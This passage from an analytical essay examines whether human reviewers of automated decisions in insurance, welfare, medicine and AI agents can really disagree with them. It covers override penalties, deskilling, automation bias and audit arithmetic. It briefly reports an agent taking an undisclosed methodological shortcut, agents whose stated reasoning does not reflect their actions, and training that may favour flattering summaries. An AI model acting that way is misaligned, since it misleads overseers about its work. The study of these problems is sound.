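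Their accounts also raise doubts about whether objecting had any effect. In 2021, employees in at least two states complained internally that physicians were ending payment for people the employees had marked as not ready to leave, including some who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor answered that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". If so, a case manager who risked her job to write a careful recommendation might still not have changed the physician's decision.

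UnitedHealth said naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care or give employees incentives to do so. A spokesperson said the 1 per cent target was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures. According to the spokesperson, missing the target led supervisors to look more closely at the reasons, and the company did not apply it to individual patients or judge anyone by it alone. A senior manager said the company did not know of the complaints about antibiotics and trains its physicians to read every document in a case.

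UnitedHealth Group now takes a more specific position in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which relies on declarations by company staff. The company says care coordinators may approve further care but may not deny it. A coordinator who can't tell whether a patient qualifies refers the case to one of about 122 physicians. Only these physicians can deny care, and according to the company they do so without relying on nH Predict. About 1,500 coordinators review patients already in nursing homes and similar facilities. They use nH Predict to help set review dates, though the company says the schedule is up to their clinical judgement.

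On paper this is a good arrangement. A nurse can say yes by herself, and a refusal needs a doctor, which makes sense if a wrong refusal does more harm than a few unnecessary days. It also shows why permission has to be examined separately from penalty. A coordinator with full permission to approve another week may still hesitate if her annual review counts the days. (The filing describes the coordinators' powers, whereas Lynch and others recalled asking for extensions and seeing most of them refused. Practice may have changed, or permission may always have looked broader on paper than it felt.)

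No court has decided who is right. Patients and their families sued in Minnesota in November 2023, and their *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the companies used the tool to end or refuse care wrongly. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two surviving contract claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued by a magistrate judge in March, left open whether the tool decides coverage. It required the company to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, on how care coordinators and physicians who make recommendations are evaluated, paid and disciplined. Those records could show any consequences staff faced for disagreeing with the tool, which descriptions of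 the coordinators' formal powers can't.

The same order cites *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report from the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, for the finding that UnitedHealth's refusals of care after hospital more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That rise fits the former employees' story, but stricter physicians or a change in the requests could also explain it. The widely cited "90% error rate" is weaker evidence still. It comes from the plaintiffs and is the share of appealed refusals that were overturned, as Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. The plaintiffs say only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, and those patients probably had stronger cases than most.

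In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until the end of December 2026 to ask that the case proceed for all affected patients, and set December 2027 as the date to be ready for trial. In September the court extended one of the earlier deadlines in its *Scheduling Order* (2026) and told the parties to propose new dates for others, so the trial may come later.

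A judge has ruled against a refusal in at least one individual case, though the refusal was by another insurer and came before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth. Frances Walter, aged 85, was in a Wisconsin nursing home with a shattered shoulder in 2019. The tool projected a stay of 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the seventeenth day. Records that Ross and Herman obtained show that a naviHealth physician cited the projection two days before the refusal when asserting that she no longer qualified. The judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and held that Walter was owed more than three weeks of treatment. The ruling does not establish how much the projection contributed to the refusal.

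### Clerks, caseworkers and nurses

Clerks in Poland's job centres had clear permission to change a computer system's results but rarely did. From 2014 the system sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on their answers to a set of questions, and the profile determined what help they could get. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that clerks changed the profile in fewer than one case in a hundred. AlgorithmWatch, a research group in Berlin, reported in *Automating Society* (2019) that clerks rarely made changes because they had too little time, feared repercussions from their supervisors, and believed the system was objective.

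Of the clerks' reasons for leaving profiles unchanged, only fear concerned the consequences of disagreeing. Removing that fear would not have given them more time or made them doubt the profile, so a promise of protection alone might have changed little. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling rules in 2018 because the government had specified the data to be collected in a regulation when the law required a statute. Poland abolished the system in 2019. Neither the ruling nor the abolition established how many of the unchanged profiles were wrong.

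A little extra work may be enough to discourage disagreement if it recurs with every case. In November 2024 the *Guardian* used documents obtained by Privacy International to describe IPIC, a British Home Office tool that recommends what immigration officials should do next in a case. An official had to tick boxes and write an explanation to reject a recommendation, but could accept one without explanation by clicking a button and confirming that she had updated the case on other systems. The Home Office described IPIC as a rules-based workflow tool and said that a caseworker reviews every recommendation on its merits. It declined to comment on whether the design favoured acceptance.

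In the model, the written explanation is part of c. It may take only a few minutes, and a conscientious official who is sure that a recommendation is wrong will presumably write it. An official who is only 60 per cent sure at the end of a long day is more likely to accept the recommendation. This is an inference from the design, though. To show that the requirement leads officials to accept bad recommendations, a study would have to compare this design with one that asks for reasons whether officials accept or reject a recommendation.

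Hospitals can let staff override an alert but penalise them if they are wrong. In June 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An alert warned that one of her patients might have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The patient had leukaemia, which can cause a high white-cell count just as sepsis can, and after fifteen years on the job Beebe thought the alert was wrong. By her account, she could override it with a doctor's approval but faced discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood as the protocol required.

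Here L is high and c is modest, and both can be defended. Sepsis kills quickly, so a hospital has good reason to require staff to be very sure before they ignore a warning. A doctor may also know something the nurse doesn't. The rule is harder to defend if nobody is held accountable for needless blood tests, which carry an infection risk for someone with leukaemia. A nurse who must find a busy doctor before she can act also has less power than the word "override" suggests.

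The same article reported a survey of 1,042 nurses by National Nurses United, a union that campaigns on the issue. About a quarter said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of those, 17 per cent said they could override it, 31 per cent said they could not, and 34 per cent needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. These percentages come from about 250 nurses who judged for themselves what was best for patients, but the results suggest that many nurses lack even formal permission to override an algorithm.

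### Who can fairly take the blame

If the officer confirms a wrong flag, her name is on the decision that stops someone's rent money. Elish, in a 2019 article, named this position the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A person in this position answers for a system she may have barely controlled.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve in the cooling system stuck open and water escaped. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They then cut back the emergency cooling water. The operators were trained and had the power to act, but the panel was misleading about the fact they most needed. Early explanations of the accident emphasized operator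 error.

Blame of this kind can come from patients' relatives as well as from investigators. The physicians who signed the refusals and the executives who set the target were not present when Lynch spoke with relatives. She told Ross and Herman that some of them screamed at her, and that she got used to explaining that she was only a messenger for naviHealth.

We usually hold that people shouldn't be blamed for failing to do what they could not do, even if they had the skill but lacked the conditions to use it. This principle clears the officer who discovers at half past four that she can no longer withdraw a confirmation, if she had no chance to find the error sooner. It does not obviously clear someone who could have prevented the harm but would have suffered for doing so. We don't excuse every harmful act because refusing would have been unpleasant, and how much we expect a person to bear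 depends on what is at stake. We might reasonably expect a case manager to accept a poor monthly score to stop a patient going home while he still needs a drip. It would be harsh to expect her to give up her livelihood to get him an extra day or two of care that he could probably manage without.

A penalty for disagreeing may be large enough to make human review useless as protection but too small to excuse a reviewer who gives in to it. If half the officers in an agency would confirm a wrong flag to avoid a bad place in the table, claimants can't rely on the agency's review. But an officer who knowingly confirmed a wrong flag for that reason still did something wrong, even if her manager did something worse by making the table. The manager's blame doesn't necessarily reduce hers, because blame isn't a fixed quantity to be divided between them.

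She is also responsible for what she signs. Even when she can't check a file, she may be able to mark it "not reviewed" or refuse to certify it. If she instead signs a statement that she has reviewed it, she is to blame for the false statement, but not for missing an error she had no chance to find. This reasoning assumes she can refuse. If the software offers only "confirm" and "clear", and she would lose her job for choosing neither, whoever designed the choice and whoever imposed it are mostly responsible for the false record.

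Companies that sell AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools, place their users in a similar position. Passi and Singh (2026) note in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a Data & Society report, that OpenAI assured users of its agent that "you're always in control" because they can interrupt it at any time. They object that a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to stop it. They warn that such users risk becoming moral crumple zones, held responsible for failures that other people's decisions shaped.

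Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows a less familiar kind of disagreement. Researchers there asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then combine the averages, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. The result happened to fall within the permitted margin, and the team found the shortcut only by reviewing the agent's steps. The lead researcher judged the answer numerically right but methodologically wrong.

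He could say so because his team sets the standard for the work. An employee whose manager counts only wrong results would find it harder. If the benefits officer objected to spreading quarterly pay evenly over thirteen weeks, and the sum in that file happened to be correct, she would have delayed a valid flag and dropped in the table. Yet an overseer needs authority to reject a method as well as a result. Her objection would help the agency more than a single correction, because the same method produces the wrong flags.

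### Making disagreement cheaper

One remedy is to require a written reason for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting one. But at two minutes each, explaining 120 decisions would take an officer four hours a day, leaving less time for checking. Dropping reasons altogether would save that time, but explanations for rejections can expose a fault in the system or a prejudiced reviewer. The agency could instead ask for reasons in a random tenth of cases, whichever way she decides. That would take 24 minutes a day, and disagreeing would no longer mean extra paperwork.

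Consequences for mistakes can also be made more equal. Suppose the agency imposes a penalty M for confirming a wrong flag. The officer should then clear a flag when

p > (L + c) / (B + L + M)

With B at 10, a penalty of 90 for wrongly clearing a flag, no routine cost and no penalty for wrongly confirming one, she had to be more than 90 per cent sure before clearing a flag. If wrongly confirming a flag also carries a penalty of 90, the threshold falls to about 47 per cent. But imposing that penalty before giving her time to check would be unfair, because she would be penalised for errors she could not have found. Reducing L is often the better choice.

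Protection from retaliation addresses the more serious consequences of disagreeing, and the EU's Platform Work Directive (2024) already provides it for some overseers. The directive covers companies that organise work through apps, such as food delivery and ride-hailing firms. These companies must give the people who oversee their automated decisions the competence, training and authority to override those decisions. The directive also protects these overseers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. The AI Act's oversight articles contain no equivalent protection, so a person who overrules an app that suspends a courier is more clearly protected than one who overrules a system that stops someone's benefits.

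Such a law is most useful after an obvious reprisal, such as dismissing an overseer the day after she overrides a decision. It helps less when her decisions gradually diverge from the system's, a supervisor starts watching her more closely, and she misses a promotion a year later for several reasons. UnitedHealth's statement that it used the 1 per cent target alongside other measures shows how hard such a case might be to prove. Employers can avoid the problem by not counting agreement with the system in performance reviews. They can instead judge overseers by having someone re-examine a sample of their decisions, both those that followed the system and those that overrode it, and count how many were right.

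Passi and Singh recommend that organisations match authority to responsibility before anything goes wrong. An organisation that deploys an agent should specify who may halt it, revoke its access, order a rerun, inspect its records, escalate a concern or contest a result before anyone relies on it. It should treat this work as part of the job and provide enough time, training and staff for it. These recommendations draw on fieldwork and earlier research, and no trial has yet shown how much they improve oversight. Drawing up the list would still help an organisation see where authority and responsibility don't match. If the benefits agency found that its officers were responsible for wrong flags but that nobody below the director could suspend the rule producing them, it would know which power to delegate.

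Health workers have sought a legal right to override technology. A California bill introduced in 2021, AB 858, would have let staff who provide direct patient care override health technology and clinical guidelines when their professional judgement required it, and would have forbidden employers to retaliate. It did not become law. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage restrict how insurers decide to end care. The agency that runs Medicare told Ross and Herman that an insurer may use software to predict a length of stay but may not end care on the prediction alone, and that a qualified clinician must first reassess the patient. This gives the patient a ground for appeal but doesn't protect the clinician whose reassessment adds a week to the stay. A nurse with a new right to override would be in much the same position if her employer could still count the extra days against her.

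## When the skill is missing, fades or was never enough

Extra time, the weekly pay records and a manager who welcomes corrections will help the warehouse worker only if the benefits officer can recognise a wrong flag. She can, after eleven years in the job. But she learned by doing work that the fraud system now does, and her successor won't have that experience. A later system may also make mistakes that neither of them could find.

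These cases are awkward for the four-step argument, which treats skill as something an employer can hire or train before providing the conditions to use it. Nussbaum recognised that skill and conditions interact, observing that people may lose an internal capability if they get no chance to use it.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that working with AI weakens a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

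Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the system was on or off. They compared examinations done without AI in the periods of about three months before and after the system's arrival. The same 19 doctors, who had nearly 28 years' experience on average, performed the examinations in both periods.

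Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

However, the workload also changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the heavier workload could itself have lowered detection by leaving doctors tired or short of time. Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and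 suggested that they might only have changed their habits.

If Osmani is right about workload, the doctors kept their internal capability but lost one of the conditions for using it. The study can't settle this, because the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, which is when most of the searching happens. On days with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients. This was also below the earlier 28.4 per cent, though the difference may be due to chance. Busier lists would lower detection on both kinds of day, but so would a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

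A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
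|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they had the AI was statistically significant. The trial doesn't rule out a modest loss, since the results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about five points.

The Polish study measured doctors' unaided work while they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian study measured it after they had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. That would help a hospital that plans to switch its system off, but not an overseer, who is still using the system when it goes wrong.

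Whether a lapse in unaided skill matters depends on what doctors do with the attention the AI frees. In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), named after the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues distinguish deference to a wrong suggestion from "skill reallocation". A doctor who can rely on the AI to mark polyps may spend less effort watching every frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. They think reallocation becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or misleading. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

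van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate audits of how well doctors perform with and without it. Practice of this kind has a price. If the gap between 22.4 and 25.3 per cent reflects a real benefit from the AI, every hundred examinations done unaided for practice would leave about three patients with an adenoma that the doctor would otherwise have found. Simulation would avoid that cost. At the benefits agency, the officer could work through a few old files each week with the fraud score hidden, which would take up time but harm nobody.

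An assessor who finds that the officer has the skill today should therefore also ask what will maintain it. Her job is one of the external conditions for using the skill, and over several years it also helps determine whether she still has it.

### When overseeing is the whole job

An endoscopist who uses AI still performs the examination, but a person who oversees an AI agent may do none of the underlying work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" because not doing the work wears down the abilities she needs to oversee it.

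In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more a system does, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what is going on, so they are least prepared when they are most needed. People overseeing AI agents also have to keep track of long plans and rapid actions while answering many requests for permission. Most requests are harmless, so people stop reading them closely. Beginners may be worse off than experts, because they may never learn enough to take over.

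Mitchell and colleagues also suggest a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate systems on signs of users' approval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make later oversight harder. In Nussbaum's terms, a decline in people's internal capabilities would then worsen their external conditions, because the agent would show them less of what they need.

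One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and expects the user to authorise it. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The first reply is persuasive about why the task is harder, but it doesn't show that people's abilities decline. The paper's evidence for decline comes from studies of other kinds of automation, users' own reports, and early findings such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. It is a position paper, and the feedback loop in particular is a testable hypothesis.

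Their remedies address both halves of Nussbaum's distinction. They propose preserving skill through regular work without AI, retraining, and rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks. They would improve conditions by enforcing breaks, grouping an agent's related actions for review, and ending productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. They also recommend that overseers record their own view before seeing the agent's. A trial published three months later tested this on doctors and medical students.

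### Right alone, wrong with the machine

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, among whom they counted 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. They then lowered the accuracy of its advice in steps, from 90 per cent in the first ten recordings to 60, 50 and finally 0 per cent. In the last ten, the picture on the screen also didn't match the sound.

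Half the participants saw the AI's advice before they heard the recording. The other half first answered on their own, then saw the advice and could revise their answer. Psychologists call the second procedure cognitive forcing, because it makes people think the case through for themselves.

Accuracy with the AI fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice did no better overall than those who saw it first. In the final block, where the AI was always wrong, they rejected only about half of its answers and got 52 per cent right, against 65 per cent for the other group. As the AI's advice failed, they would have done better to keep their initial answers, which had not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks.

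Six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. Even when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, only 18 said they had noticed.

They had most of what the earlier steps of the test require. They could replay each recording as often as they liked, and they made the final classification. But an assessor who tested their skill without the AI would have overestimated how well they would do with it. An assessor therefore has to ask twice, once with the fraud score hidden and once with it on the screen, whether the officer would recognise an error given the complete file, no deadline and nobody watching.

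The experiment has limits. The AI deteriorated faster than a hospital system probably would, and the participants had no patient in front of them. The last block combined wrong advice with mismatched pictures, so the researchers can't separate their effects. Cognitive forcing might also work better with training or richer information. Schlicker and colleagues add that it may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, even though it did not help them catch errors here. That would be a reason to keep the procedure as practice, but this evidence doesn't support a hospital relying on it as a safeguard.

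### Is automation bias inside the person?

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, looks like an internal defect because it concerns how a person thinks. The philosopher Foltin (2025), in *Problém autonómie subjektu v Nussbaumovej teórii spôsobilostí* (*The Problem of the Autonomy of the Subject in Nussbaum's Theory of Capabilities*), argues that Nussbaum gives such inner obstacles too little attention. Her theory deals at length with food, schooling, rights and protection from violence, but less with self-deception or oppression that people have come to accept as normal.

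Foltin acknowledges that Nussbaum's *Political Emotions* (2013) discusses Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people agreed with a group's plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines, and Stanley Milgram's, in which people obeyed instructions to give what they believed were painful electric shocks. But he complains that she never built these findings into her capabilities theory. This seems fair. Her internal capabilities include self-confidence, but her theory doesn't explain why a reviewer who is ready to contradict a machine in the morning might not be by the afternoon.

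In the heart-sound trial, participants who answered first grew less confident in their initial answers as the AI deteriorated, even though those answers stayed about as accurate. Their trust in the AI fell more slowly. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the system. Confidence is internal, but a misleading statement about the AI may have undermined it here.

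Two kinds of comparison help to separate the effects of the person from those of her surroundings. The first compares different people in the same surroundings. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5 per cent of the time when an AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40 per cent when it suggested a wrong one, and the pattern differed between those who had finished their training and those who had not. In the time-pressure experiment, pathologists with longer service relied somewhat less on the AI. These differences suggest that something internal to the person matters. But experience made no difference in the heart-sound trial, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in which wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

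The other comparison gives different information to the same people, or similar ones. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) reports a controlled study in which 272 participants received information about an AI's performance in one of five forms. Participants made better decisions when they saw how the AI had done on earlier cases like the present one, especially when it was confident and wrong, but seeing its overall accuracy did not help. They didn't report understanding the system any better, so the information seems to have improved their decisions without first making them more knowledgeable.

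Automation bias therefore seems to be both a tendency that most people share and a product of the screen, which can encourage or restrain it. An employer who wants to reduce it may need to give training or a different job to a reviewer who defers far more than her colleagues do. If nearly all the reviewers defer, the employer should change what they see or stop relying on them for that check.

The trial also shows how a familiar list of conditions can hide the problem. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists knowledge of the system, time, authority and a practical ability to intervene. Schlicker's participants had the last three and some knowledge of the system, but that knowledge was out of date. They could hardly have updated it themselves, because nobody told them which answers were right.

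### Errors that no reviewer could find

In 2022 Ben Green made the broadest case that people can't do what oversight rules demand. His paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and drew this conclusion from the evidence then available. He argued that the policies therefore offer false security and let agencies and suppliers escape responsibility for faulty systems. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works, and to win public approval for it, before they adopt an algorithm.

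Newer evidence, including the heart-sound trial, supports part of this. Sánchez describes another trial, on open-ended diagnosis, in which physicians scored 74 per cent without the language model GPT-4 and 76 per cent with it, a difference well within chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent. Since the physicians failed to benefit from a system that was better than they were at the trial's written cases, it would be surprising if they could reliably pick out the few cases it got wrong.

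Other results suggest that "unable" is too strong as a general verdict. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and false alarms were no more common. The trial shows that people and AI can work well together, but it doesn't show that people are good at correcting AI, because it compared two ways of organising screening and didn't count how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. The hotline screeners in Allegheny County are closer to what Green had in mind, and they followed wrong scores less often than right ones. Even in the last block of the heart-sound trial, participants rejected more than half of the wrong answers. It would still be fair to call people unreliable in many of these cases.

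Sánchez judges that most evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak study designs. It therefore seems sounder to require evidence about each proposed oversight arrangement, as Green does, than to draw a general conclusion about human ability.

Some arithmetic shows why the task gets harder as systems improve. Let a be the share of a system's outputs that are right, h the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer rejects, and f the share of right outputs that she rejects by mistake. If every rejection leads to the opposite answer, as with normal and abnormal heart sounds, then

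accuracy with the reviewer = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

She improves on the system only if (1 − a)h is greater than af, or

h / f > a / (1 − a)

| System's accuracy | How many times likelier she must be to reject a wrong output than a right one |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 96% | 24 |
| 99% | 99 |

If a system is 96 per cent accurate, a reviewer who rejects one in twenty of its right outputs makes the results worse even if she catches every error. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, the AI was 90 per cent accurate but participants using it reached only 81 per cent, so they must have rejected at least one in eleven of its right answers.

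More authority can't repair such a role, because it gives greater effect to all of her rejections, including the mistaken ones. More time helps only if she can use it to get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, and the physicians who could replay a recording as often as they liked still didn't tell them apart well enough.

(The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a needless rejection, the required ratio falls to a tenth of the figure in the table. A reviewer may then be worth having even though she lowers the overall accuracy, but whoever appoints her should say so.)

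In other roles, the reviewer has no evidence that could show whether the system is right. The flag on the warehouse worker was wrong about the past, and payslips could prove it. If the agency bought a system that predicted which claimants would commit fraud next year, the officer could check a claimant's address and employment history but not the prediction itself, because no document yet shows what the claimant will do. She would be no more able to check it with a whole day for each file than with two minutes.

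*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that AI agents can reach right outputs for wrong reasons, so users have to review how an agent worked as well as what it produced. But Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which an agent's stated reasoning did not reflect what had driven its actions. A reviewer might spend an hour reading such reasoning without learning why the agent acted as it did.

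For these roles, training the reviewer or assigning someone better fails, and so does improving her conditions. Nussbaum's basic, or innate, capabilities become relevant here after all, because all adults share limits on attention and judgement that restrict what any of them can learn to do. When a task exceeds those limits, an employer has to give the reviewer a narrower task that she can perform, find the ability elsewhere, or not use the system for that decision.

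### Borrowing the missing ability

Nussbaum holds that people with severe cognitive disabilities should have the same central capabilities as everyone else, even if a surrogate has to exercise some of them. A guardian might vote on behalf of someone who can't form a view about the candidates, much as guardians already look after property. The surrogate then provides part of the internal capability itself, not just better conditions for using it.

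This suggests that an overseer could borrow ability from a colleague or a tool. But Nussbaum's reason for surrogates doesn't apply to overseers. She wants the disabled person to count as a political equal, so it matters that the guardian votes in that person's name and interests. The benefits officer is more like the guardian, since she acts for claimants who can't inspect the fraud system. If someone else can protect the claimants better, the agency may give that person the whole check without wronging the officer.

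If the officer and a second expert each miss half of the wrong flags, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss a quarter. But if both miss the same half because they both trust the quarterly total, the second review adds nothing. Software that checked the flags by spreading pay evenly over thirteen weeks would add nothing either, however fast it ran.

Sometimes a person in a different position can help more than a more skilled person in the same one. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may detect malfunctions more easily than physicians can, because they can monitor many cases at once. In the second block of their experiment, the AI gave four wrong answers out of ten. A system that was 96 per cent accurate would do that badly less than once in 2,000 sets of ten. Someone who had the confirmed diagnoses would have had good reason to stop the AI after twenty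 recordings, whereas most participants hadn't noticed a problem after forty. In practice, confirmed diagnoses may take weeks to arrive, so monitoring would protect later patients better than the first ones.

Tools can also supply some abilities. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for properties that can be checked without judgement. At the benefits agency, a short program could mark every flag that rests on a quarterly total, so that a newcomer sees what the experienced officer sees. She could also be shown the system's past performance on similar cases, as Wang's participants were, which could warn her that it often gets such claims wrong. This record would be less useful just after a faulty update, when it would still look good.

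Borrowed ability also needs the right conditions. The officer has to know what the program doesn't check, or she may assume an unmarked flag has been verified. The monitoring team has to receive the confirmed results and be able to suspend the system when those results look bad. If it can only report to a committee that meets every three months, the hospital will have a team that can recognise the failure but can't stop it.

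## Telling agreement from inability to refuse

Suppose the benefits agency buys a better fraud system, which is wrong about only 30 flags in every 1,000. A year later, two of the agency's officers have each confirmed 97 per cent of their flags. The director concludes that they agree with the system because it is nearly always right. A lawyer for the claimants concludes that they confirm whatever it flags because they have no real chance to refuse, and the agency's log is consistent with either explanation.

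Sen's comparison of fasting and starving, which Nussbaum also uses, closely fits this case. An officer who confirms a flag after checking it and finding it right is like a hunger striker, who could have eaten, while one who confirms it because she had no time to check is like a refugee who had no food.

The comparison also suggests how to tell an officer who agrees from one who can't refuse. If the government met the hunger striker's demands, she would eat, while the refugee would go on starving. Similarly, an officer who can refuse will normally do so when a flag is wrong, because then she has a reason to. An assessor therefore has to know which flags are wrong, and the log doesn't record that.

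### What override rates can show

Suppose each officer handled 1,000 flags, 30 of them wrong. The first cleared exactly those 30. The second had no time to check any of them, but she thought never clearing a flag would look bad, so she cleared 30 at random. Since 3 per cent of the flags were wrong, she could expect to catch 30 × 0.03 = 0.9 errors.

| | Flags confirmed | Errors caught | Errors confirmed | Correct flags cleared |
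|---|---|---|---|---|
| First officer | 970 (97%) | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Second officer | 970 (97%) | About 1 | About 29 | About 29 |

There is a 40 per cent chance that the second officer caught no errors. If the agency set a minimum override rate, she could meet it without opening a file. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) likewise says that high correction rates don't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends combining them with reviews of individual cases.

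Override rates are more useful when compared with the system's measured error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI systems that write, defend and test software, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. That inference is sound over a long record but not over 50 flags, because there is a 22 per cent chance that none of the 50 was wrong. Even a rate that is plainly too low doesn't show whether the officer lacks skill, time, authority or the will to use them. A penalty for clearing flags can also keep the rate low when she has found the errors.

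Signs of activity can also mislead, because reviewers can look diligent in a log of their actions and still miss a defect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent as it wrote software. They ran tests and inspected its output, but they didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had.

The agency could instead audit the approvals, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends. A specialist with the full file would re-examine a random sample of the flags each officer confirmed. About 3 per cent of the second officer's confirmations are wrong, so the chance of finding no error in 100 of them is roughly 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 5 per cent. An audit of that size would nearly always tell the two officers apart.

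By the same arithmetic, an auditor needs about 3/q cases in a row without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below q. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses this rule to decide when an organisation can safely skip review. In its study, 140 documents without an error put the error rate below 2.1 per cent at the same level of confidence.

Audits have the advantage of examining real errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies do something similar continuously by recording which AI-generated outputs a person reviewed, what defects later emerged, how serious they were and how long they took to find. But at twenty minutes a file, auditing 100 of each officer's approvals takes over 33 hours. In some jobs the right answer emerges months later or never, which is a reason to use cases whose answers the assessor already knows.

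### Planted errors at airports

A seeded error is a known error that an assessor places among real cases to see whether the reviewer catches it. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects. The idea of seeding errors predates airport security, and Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

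The most established version is threat image projection, which airports use. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had inserted one. If it had, she examines the bag again without the image, and if it hadn't, staff inspect the bag further. The inserted images also provide practice, which matters because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear, such as real bombs.

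Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these events, involving 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to distinguish a good screener from a lucky one. The standard measure is

reliability = variance in true skill / variance in observed scores

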